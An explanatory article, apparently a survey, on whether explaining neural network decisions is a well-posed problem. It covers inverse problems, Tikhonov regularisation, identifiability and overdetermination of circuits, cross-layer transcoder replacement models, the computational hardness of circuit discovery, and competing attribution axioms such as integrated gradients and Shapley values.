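# Is explaining a neural network's decision a well-posed problem?

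## What would make explaining a decision a well-posed problem?

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to find out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers that govern this chain are the network's weights, which are set by training. The intermediate results for a particular input are its activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all the weights and activations, but a large network has billions of weights, and a printout would not help a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank's model turned down the application. An explanation has to be much shorter, and researchers have to infer it.

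In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes only a little when the data change a little. A problem that fails any of these is ill posed. Hadamard was thinking of the equations of physics, but the conditions make sense wherever someone reasons from evidence to a conclusion. Li (2026), for example, uses them in *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* to diagnose fragile findings in economics, psychology and anthropology.

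### Inverse problems

The conditions often fail in inverse problems, where one infers an unknown from the observations it would produce. A CT scan is the textbook example. The scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions, and each reading gives the total absorption along one line. Calculating the readings from known tissue is easy because physics determines them. The radiologist has the inverse problem of inferring the tissue from the readings.

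Any of Hadamard's conditions can fail here. Detector noise can produce readings that no body would give exactly. If the beams come from only a few directions, two different bodies can give the same readings. Stability is a problem even with beams from every direction, because fine detail affects the readings only faintly. In the analysis in *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues, 2025), a pattern of order *k* in the tissue (higher *k* means finer detail) appears in the readings with strength proportional to 1/√(*k* + 1). A pattern of order 99 is therefore ten times weaker in the readings than one of order 0. To recover it, the reconstruction has to amplify that part of the readings ten times more, including the noise, and this factor grows without limit as the detail gets finer.

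Mathematicians used to assume that a better measuring set-up would always fix an ill-posed problem. According to Kirisits and colleagues, specialists now accept that most practical inverse problems are ill posed, for instance in medical imaging and geophysics.

### What is unknown when nothing is hidden?

A natural objection is that a network is nothing like a patient. The patient's tissue is hidden, but one can inspect every weight of a network, rerun any computation and overwrite any activation, so there seems to be nothing left to infer.

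The simpler description is missing because engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Training produces weights that work, but they are unlabelled. The inverse problem is to infer the description from the network's responses: its outputs on chosen inputs, its activations, and the changes that follow when a researcher alters something inside. The forward problem is to predict those responses from a candidate description. For example, if the applicant's postcode explains the refusal, then a different postcode should change the decision, and a different first name should not.

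In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this gap between observing a network's internals and inferring a mechanism. A researcher may decode a variable from the activations even though the network doesn't use it. The data also depend partly on how the researcher collects them. In activation patching, for example, a researcher copies activations from one run of the network into another and observes the output. The result can vary with how the researcher corrupted the input and measured the output.

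A network is always a perfect description of itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that each part of a network is an interpretation of itself, though a trivial and not very useful one. We have to infer an explanation instead of reading it off the network because we want something shorter, in terms a person can follow. Wanting a shorter description also makes the problem different from a CT scan in a way that no measurement can remove. A body has definite tissue whether or not anyone scans it, but whether a network has one definite short description is part of the question.

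### Four kinds of explanation

Researchers look for short descriptions of several kinds.

- An attribution is a score for each input feature (a pixel, a word, a field on a form), meant to state how much it contributed to the output. Researchers compute the scores from the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input, or from what happens when they replace parts of the input with reference values.
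- A feature, in the internal sense, is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers find features by training a simple classifier, a probe, to read a named property from the activations, or by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.
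- A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. Researchers find it by disabling or overwriting components and keeping those that make a difference.
- An algorithm is a procedure stated in ordinary variables, such as "add the digits, then carry". Researchers usually propose the algorithm first and then look for an alignment map, a function that matches the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. (The name has nothing to do with AI alignment.)

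These explanations answer different questions. Barez and colleagues note that attributions show which inputs matter but not how the network processes them. Even a single word can refer to several objects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives possible meanings of "feature" that include a single neuron, a direction, an element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and a node in a circuit. Success with one object also doesn't rule out others. For example, researchers have found a direction in the activations of language models that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the direction is the only way the model represents refusal, or that it captures all of it.

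### Two small examples

Non-uniqueness and instability both appear in problems small enough to solve by hand. Suppose someone wants to explain a network with two inputs by the formula

output = *a* × (first input) + *b* × (second input),

where *a* and *b* state how much each input counts. A single test, with the inputs 1 and 2, gives the output 2. The explanation must then satisfy

*a* + 2*b* = 2.

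Infinitely many pairs fit the data. Adding any multiple of (2, −1) to a solution gives another, because the two changes cancel. To report one answer, the researcher needs a regulariser, an added preference that picks one solution. A common choice is the smallest sum of squares, which gives (0.4, 0.8). Another is the smallest sum of absolute values, which gives (0, 1), whose absolute values sum to 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8).

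Each unit of *b* contributes twice as much to the output as a unit of *a*, so a penalty proportional to size is smallest when everything is put into *b*. A penalty that grows with the square of size weighs large values more heavily, so it is smallest when the contribution is split between *a* and *b*. As an explanation of the decision, (0.4, 0.8) means the network relied on both inputs, while (0, 1) means it ignored the first. Both fit the evidence perfectly, so the choice between them depends only on the regulariser.

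Now suppose there are two tests. The inputs 1 and 1 give the output 2, and the inputs 1 and 1.001 give 2.001:

*a* + *b* = 2
*a* + 1.001*b* = 2.001

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.001*b* = 0.001, so the only solution is (1, 1), and the two inputs count equally. If the last reading had been 2.002 instead of 2.001, the solution would have been (0, 2). An error of about 0.05% would therefore have removed the first input from the explanation. The two test inputs are almost the same, so nearly all the information about how *a* differs from *b* comes from a tiny difference between the outputs, which a tiny error can obscure.

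Strictly speaking, the pair of equations is well posed, since its solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data. Li distinguishes this situation, ill-conditioning, from an outright failure to be well posed. The condition number limits how much a relative error in the data can grow in the solution, and for this pair it is about 4,000. In practice, an ill-conditioned problem can be as troublesome as an ill-posed one.

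### Tikhonov regularisation

The best-known general treatment for both troubles carries the name of the Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov. Write *F*(*x*) for the observations that a candidate solution *x* would produce, and *y* for the actual, noisy observations. Instead of solving *F*(*x*) = *y*, one looks for the *x* that minimises

‖*F*(*x*) − *y*‖² + α‖*x* − *x*₀‖².

The first term measures how badly *x* fits the data. The second measures how far *x* lies from *x*₀, a guess based on prior beliefs about the solution. The positive number α sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, and should be larger when the data are noisier. Kirisits and colleagues list what the method guarantees under a mild continuity condition on *F*. A minimiser exists for any data, and it is stable for a fixed α. If a solution exists, the minimisers approach a true solution as the noise level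 δ shrinks to zero, provided that α also goes to zero, but slowly enough that δ²/α does too. If there are several true solutions, the minimisers approach one closest to *x*₀.

The unstable pair of equations shows a benefit and a drawback of this method. With α = 0.01 and the prior guess (0, 0), the method returns (0.997, 0.998), to three decimals, whether the reading is 2.001 or 2.002, so the error no longer changes the answer at that precision. But with the original reading, 2.001, and the prior guess (0, 2), it returns (0, 2), to within a thousandth. The data determine the sum of *a* and *b* but barely constrain their difference, so the difference comes mostly from the prior guess. A user who saw only the stable output could not tell how much it depended on that guess.

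This is true of ill-posed problems in general. Kirisits and colleagues stress that without further prior information about the solution, nobody can quantify the error of a regularised answer, and the approximation can be arbitrarily poor. Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026), in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, add a related restriction called the Bakushinsky veto, under which a method that guarantees a stable solution to an ill-posed problem must explicitly use the error level in the data. Methods without that information are adequate only if the problem is already stable, or becomes stable when the solutions are restricted to a suitable set. Engineers also use the name "regularisation" for the penalties they add when training neural networks, but they usually set the strength of these penalties by trial and error, without reference to the noise level.

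Haltmeier and Nguyen (2020) point out in *Regularization of Inverse Problems by Neural Networks* that stopping an optimisation early or working on a coarse grid also has a regularising effect, which the designer of an algorithm may never notice. In interpretability, some of the preferences are explicit. A sparse autoencoder favours few active directions, and a circuit search usually favours few components. Like the guess *x*₀, these preferences have the most influence where the network's responses constrain the explanation least.

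### Explanation tasks

To apply Hadamard's conditions to a network one needs a precise statement of the problem, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supplies one. (The title recalls a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to track the emotions in photographs of people.) The paper treats an explanation as a stand-in for the network, a simpler model that should give the same answers to chosen questions. An explanation task has three ingredients:

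- a collection of queries, with a probability distribution μ that states how much each one matters. A query may be about ordinary behaviour ("what is the output on this input?") or about an intervention ("what would the output be if this activation were zero?");
- a set *E* of allowed explanations, for example all circuits in the network or all linear formulas;
- an error measure *D*, which compares the explanation's answer to a query with the network's own.

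The risk of an explanation *e* is its average error over the queries:

*L*(*e*) = average, over queries *q* drawn from μ, of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer of *e* to *q*).

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has that risk, apart from differences declared trivial in advance, such as a rotation of the coordinate axes. Otherwise, the tied explanations form an equivalence class, and an honest report would give the whole class. For the single test above, with squared error, the risk is (2 − *a* − 2*b*)², which is zero everywhere on the line *a* + 2*b* = 2, so that line is the equivalence class.

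Quite different methods fit this scheme, as a comparison adapted from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows.

| Kind of explanation | Allowed explanations | Typical query | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Additive scores for the inputs, relative to a baseline | How does the output change around this input? | Gap between the network's output and the sum of the scores |
| Features (by probe) | Simple classifiers that read activations | Which label goes with these activations? | Classification error |
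| Circuit | Subsets of the network's components | What is the output with everything outside the circuit disabled? | Distance between the two output distributions |
| Algorithm | Alignment maps from internal states to the algorithm's variables | What is the output after swapping internal values between two inputs? | Share of wrong predictions |

Hadamard's conditions now have a definite meaning. Existence means that at least one allowed explanation has an acceptably low risk. If even the best one answers the queries badly, the set *E* does not suit the network. Uniqueness is identifiability. Stability needs a separate check, because a task can have a single best explanation that a slight change in the network's answers would overturn. The pair of equations with the solution (1, 1) is one such task.

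The scheme also shows that "explain this decision" is not yet specified enough to be well or ill posed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that no explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but that the best explanation is an objective matter once someone has fixed the queries, the allowed explanations and the error measure. Some researchers are realists, who think that a network implements one true algorithm and that interpretability should discover it. They also need identifiability, meaning that the evidence has to single out that algorithm. A researcher can still choose the task so that a favourite explanation wins, but the formalism makes this choice visible, so readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption rather than a finding.

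In practice, researchers often report a low risk as if it showed that an explanation is unique. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on the assumptions its causal claim depends on, and eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the network's outputs, in place of those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a second audit, of thirty papers, used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the counts don't show how common this practice is across the field. Their point that "Validation is not identification" holds however common it is, because the pairs (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1) would both get a perfect score.

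### Underspecification and overdetermination

Several explanations can fit equally well for two reasons. One is underspecification, which means the observations are too few or too weak to separate them. The equation *a* + 2*b* = 2 is an example. If the network is a linear formula, *a* and *b* each have one true value, and another test with the inputs 1 and 0 would reveal *a*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* finds this problem mainly in attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders.

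Overdetermination lies in the network itself, when several mechanisms inside it are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, such as circuit discovery. The paper works through the smallest possible example. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of the nodes is 1. The output always equals the input, and either node alone is enough to produce it. There are four candidate circuits: neither node, A alone, B alone, or both. The researcher tests each one by setting the nodes outside it to 0 and comparing the outputs with the original ones. The empty circuit fails whenever the input is 1, but the other three make no errors.

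A preference for small circuits does not break the tie. It rules out the circuit with both nodes, which is the best candidate, and leaves A against B. Since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no preference that treats them alike can choose between them. Interventions show why the circuit with both nodes is best. If A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every such result. The interventions to try are obvious in this network, but finding them is an open problem in a large network, where backup pathways may come into play only in some contexts. The two kinds of tie also need different remedies, broadly a narrower set of explanations for underspecification and richer interventions for overdetermination.

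### Sampling error

Neither kind of tie is sampling error, though all three can lead two research teams to report different explanations of the same network. Sampling error arises because researchers test finitely many inputs, and it shrinks as they test more. Suppose half of all inputs to the two-node network are 1, so the true risk of the empty circuit is 0.5. An estimate from 100 random inputs will typically miss this by about 0.05, and an estimate from 10,000 by about 0.005. But the estimated risks of A alone and B alone are exactly zero whether researchers test one input or a million, so the two remain tied.

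Confidence intervals, repeated runs and corrections for multiple comparisons address the first kind of uncertainty. Comparing the result with one from a network with random weights can expose a method that would find an explanation in any network. But if A and B still disagree while both score perfectly, more data of the same kind will not resolve the disagreement.

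## Does a short and faithful explanation exist, and can it be found?

A network is trivially a perfect explanation of itself, so the existence of a faithful explanation is only in doubt when the allowed explanations are much smaller than the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* assesses whether one exists by the residual risk, which is the lowest risk that any allowed explanation achieves. If the residual risk is high, the task is misspecified.

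A task can be misspecified, meaning that no allowed explanation matches the network exactly, and still have exactly one best explanation. Suppose a network has two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and outputs their product. If the allowed explanations are the formulas *a* × (first input) + *b* × (second input) + *c*, the average squared error is 1 + *a*² + *b*² + *c*². The unique best explanation sets all three numbers to zero, so it gives neither input any weight, although flipping either input always flips the output. Adding a term for the product of the inputs reduces the smallest possible error from 1 to zero.

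Allowing larger explanations can only lower the residual risk, so whether a short and faithful explanation exists depends on how long it may be and how much error is tolerable. In practice, researchers know only the risk of the best explanation they have found, which is an upper limit on the residual risk. If the risk of that explanation is high, there may be no good explanation, or the search may have missed it.

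### Replacement models

The most ambitious attempts to find out have used language models. These models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It reproduces the MLPs' outputs as sums of a few active features from a large dictionary, and a feature at one layer can contribute to all later layers. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs and leaving the attention layers unchanged gives a replacement model.

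A transcoder with 10 million features had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on a small 18-layer research model, with an average of 88 features active at each token. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active at each token.

These errors accumulate as each layer passes its output to the next. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases. Agreement can be much higher on narrower material. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched 98.7% of tokens on a set of task prompts. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so the gap between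 these results doesn't measure progress.

### How much of one output can a graph explain?

To study a single output, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each MLP output that the replacement model misses, and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The corrected model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because of these corrections. In the attribution graph, the nodes are input tokens, active features and outputs, and the edges show how strongly one node affects another. The corrections appear as error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation.

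Two scores measure how much of the influence in the graph comes from sources other than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes. Suppose the output depends on one feature, which depends on a second, which depends on a token, and 10% of the input at each of these three steps comes from an error node. Completeness is then 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. On one example prompt, a graph from Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

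A full graph is far too large to read, so researchers prune it and count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt that asked the 2025 system to complete an acronym, pruning had this effect:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

At 27 nodes a person can take in the whole graph, but over 40% of the influence on its nodes is then unexplained.

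Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. By their own rough estimate, it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they said that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One successful case was a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

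The failures have at least two causes. When a user used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model picked option B because of a feature active on that option, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. That step depended on attention, which the method takes as given. A graph can score well even if it omits a crucial step like this, because the scores don't measure such gaps.

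### Progress in 2026

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, improved the training of cross-layer transcoders. They fixed a total of 360 active features per token and let training distribute them across layers, rather than giving every layer the same number. This moved more features to the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. On Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion parameters, the fraction of variance unexplained (0 for a perfect reconstruction, 1 for one no better than always guessing the average) fell from 32.2% with the usual recipe to 27.1%, with 20% fewer active features. The replacement score rose from 0.589 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.897 to 0.902. For two much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.8 and 0.95.

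Larger dictionaries reduce the unexplained fraction slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that it falls in proportion to *m*^(−0.16), where *m* is the number of features per layer, so doubling the dictionary cuts it by about 11%. Halving it would take a dictionary about 76 times larger, if the trend continued far beyond the fourfold range they tested. Allowing more active features also reduces the unexplained fraction, but makes each explanation longer.

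Lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean a better account of the output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active of a model's own neurons and trained a small linear correction to their output. The result matched the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the activations worse. The choice of error measure therefore affects which kind of explanation has the lower risk.

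Whether a short and faithful explanation exists also depends on the queries it must answer. When Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both the corrected replacement and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. A replacement that predicts the output well may thus be a poor guide to the effects of interventions.

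A good score does not automatically carry over when developers update the network. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model and kept the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06. The scores did not change appreciably on prompts about neighbouring facts.

### Searching for a short explanation

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it by checking every candidate can take too long. A network of 300 components has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, subsets, and each one is a candidate circuit. A computer testing a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to test them all.

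A search can be easy even when there are a huge number of candidates. A road map contains an enormous number of routes between two cities, yet navigation software finds the shortest one quickly because it can rule out most of them without checking each one. Computational complexity theory studies which problems allow such shortcuts. It calls an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked efficiently. Most experts believe that no efficient algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

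In *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard*, Macdonald and colleagues (2020) studied explanations that consist of a set of inputs. They count a set as relevant if fixing those inputs and randomising the rest keeps the network's score nearly constant. On a loan form, for example, income and existing debt would form a relevant set if random values in all the other fields hardly changed the score. The size of the set trades off against the change in the score, and the best explanation is the smallest set that keeps the change within a chosen tolerance.

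Macdonald and colleagues proved that finding the size of this smallest set is NP-hard, and so is approximating it within any non-trivial factor. Returning all the inputs is always valid but may include far more than necessary. Unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm, no efficient method can guarantee a much smaller set for every network, even when a small relevant set exists. Many attribution methods rank the inputs by score and keep the top ones, which amounts to a greedy search for the smallest set with no guarantee of coming close.

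### Which circuit questions are hard?

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies the same kind of analysis to circuits. Its theorems concern multilayer perceptrons, which are also a component of language models. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when the other neurons are removed. The table gives some of the results.

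| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do at most *u* neurons suffice to reproduce the output on one given input? | NP-complete (NP-hard, but easy to check) |
| Do at most *u* neurons suffice on every possible input? | Complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to contain harder problems than NP |
| Can removing at most *u* neurons change the output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one list of inputs but not to another? | Polynomial time |
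| Which circuit suffices on one input and includes at least one known neuron it cannot lose? | Polynomial time |

The first two rows differ because checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, while checking it on all inputs may require trying every combination. A network with 100 on/off inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail on other inputs.

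Making the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Under a standard conjecture, no algorithm for finding a small sufficient circuit has a running time that grows steeply only with the network's depth. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation, including methods guaranteed to find a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest.

The last row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit, which can be found quickly. If removing all the neurons changes the output, then removing them one at a time, in any order, must break the behaviour at some step. The circuit just before that step, together with the neuron whose removal broke it, is a valid answer. For 300 neurons this takes at most 300 tests instead of 2³⁰⁰. But the circuit may be almost as large as the network, since only one of its neurons is known to matter.

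Some questions are manageable when restricted to a small group of neurons. For example, one can find out whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of neurons in the group by testing every subset. A group of ten has only 1,024 subsets, however large the network is.

Practical circuit searches are fast because they don't have to find the smallest circuit. A widely used algorithm goes through components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has little effect on the output. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why it often returns useful circuits with superfluous parts. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) requires computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of component locations. This makes larger searches feasible but doesn't guarantee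 that they find the smallest faithful circuit.

### Are trained networks easier?

These are worst-case results. To prove that a problem is hard, theorists typically translate a known hard problem into a network built for the purpose. Assuming the usual conjectures, the theorems rule out an efficient method that works on every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Training might produce networks with enough structure for a simple search to succeed.

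There is some evidence that short, faithful explanations exist. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated which subgraph of each size best approximates a language model's full output. In a variety of models, a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the head of the output distribution (the most likely next tokens). Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that closely match these neurons, and removing the features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This shows that the neurons matter a great deal, but not that they are a complete explanation.

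Search methods have also improved. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, recasts circuit discovery as an optimisation problem to avoid the inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations of earlier methods. NP-complete questions also have a practical advantage, since one can translate them into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, which existing solvers often handle well despite its worst-case difficulty. Redundancy inside a network could help too, since a search is more likely to find a sufficient circuit if there are many, though the circuit it finds is then less likely to be unique.

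Adolfi and colleagues nevertheless think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are not easy to explain in general. Different heuristic searches often find different circuits, many of which are not faithful to the network. Some developers try to avoid the problem by training networks to be simple inside, but most existing networks were not trained that way.

The behaviour itself may also lack a short description at the level of features. Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features prominent on two-digit addition problems in the 18-layer model. Addition should be a favourable case, because people know a short procedure for it and researchers can test every pair of two-digit numbers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku they found many heuristics in parallel, such as "the answer is around 50" and "the answer ends in 5", instead of one step-by-step procedure. They also mislabelled some features at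 first. One that detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 looked like a feature for any sum ending in 5. The completeness and replacement scores would have been the same with either label, because they measure only how much influence passes through features.

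## Is there one correct way to divide a decision among the inputs?

Suppose a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.8 and a typical applicant 0.3. An attribution divides the difference of 0.5 among the fields on the form, for example 0.4 to existing debt and 0.1 to income. The typical applicant is the baseline, the reference input against which the attribution measures each contribution. If *f* is the network's output, *x* the input and *x*′ the baseline, the scores *a*₁ to *a*ₙ have to satisfy

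*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

This requirement is called completeness. It is one equation in *n* unknowns, so with two or more inputs it has infinitely many solutions. On a form with 20 fields, 19 of the scores can take any value, and the last one makes up the difference. Choosing among these solutions requires another criterion.

### Four answers for one small function

The function *f* = *x*₁² × *x*₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the scores should add up to 1.

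The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input moves slightly. Here it is (2*x*₁*x*₂, *x*₁²), or (2, 1), which adds up to 3. Another simple method sets one input at a time to zero and records how far the output falls. Because the output is a product, setting either input to zero brings it down to 0, so each input gets credit for the whole output. The scores are (1, 1), which add up to 2.

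Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) d*t*.

On this line both inputs equal *t*, so the gradient is (2*t*², *t*²) and its average is (2/3, 1/3).

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. Let *v*(*S*) be the output when the inputs in the set *S* have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. The score of input *i* is

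*a*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *i*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* in a random order. In other words, one switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, and averages what each switch adds over all possible orders. In the example, the first switch never changes the output and the second always raises it to 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2).

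| Method | Question | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if this input moves slightly? | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Resetting one input | How much does the output fall if only this input returns to its baseline value? | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | If all inputs move from the baseline in step, how much of the rise comes through this one? | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 0) |
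| Shapley values | If the inputs switch over in random order, how much does this one add on average? | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, but they use different information about the function. Shapley values depend only on the outputs at the four combinations of actual and baseline values, where *x*₁² × *x*₂ and *x*₁ × *x*₂ are equal. Integrated gradients depends on the outputs in between, so squaring the first input gives it twice as much of the rise as the second.

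Changing the baseline to (0, 1) removes the difference. The output there is still 0, so the total to divide is still 1, but the second input already has its baseline value and gets no credit. For the same reason, integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline gives every black pixel in a photograph a score of zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

### Do axioms settle the choice?

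Attributions are hard to test by experiment. If blanking out the highest-scoring pixels lowers the network's confidence, the scores may be right, or the confidence may have dropped because the network was not trained on images with holes. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find a test that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the network or side effects of altering the input, so they looked for axioms, properties that any good method should have.

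Some of these axioms are hard to dispute. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should get a non-zero score. The gradient can violate this. If a function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on, its gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks with the same output on every input to get the same scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example where applying Shapley values layer by layer violates this axiom. For the product of three inputs, all equal to 1 and with a baseline of zero, the scores are (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it starts with the last two.

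Two further axioms are that an input the function doesn't use should get zero, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks should be the weighted sum of their scores. Together with completeness and implementation invariance, these leave the path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, and averages of them. That is still a very large family. For *x*₁² × *x*₂, the path *x*₂ = *x*₁ᵏ gives the second input a score of *k*/(*k* + 2). The straight line (*k* = 1) gives it 1/3, but *k* = 8 gives it 0.8 and *k* = 0.5 gives it 0.2. By choosing the path, one can get any division in which both scores are positive.

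One way to narrow the family is to require symmetry, meaning that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only single path that always satisfies this. Shapley values satisfy it too, but they average over all the paths that switch one input at a time. The two methods disagree even on a function as simple as the minimum of two numbers. For the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, which sets the minimum, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were promoting integrated gradients, conceded that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

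Sundararajan and Najmi showed which extra axioms make the answer unique. Shapley values with a baseline and integrated gradients both give the same scores whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose we add to this requirement that if the function never falls as an input rises, that input's score must not fall either. Then only Shapley values with a baseline remain. If we instead require that scores be proportional to the inputs whenever the function depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, only integrated gradients remains. For example, (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ equals 216 at (5, 1). Integrated gradients gives scores of 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while Shapley values are 170 and 46.

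A set of axioms can thus characterise a single method, as in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), but someone still has to choose the axioms. They act as a regulariser, like choosing whether to solve *a* + 2*b* = 2 by minimising the sum of squares or the sum of absolute values. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is fair for the last pair of axioms but less so for implementation invariance, since few users would want scores that depend on the order of a multiplication.

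### What does it mean for an input to be absent?

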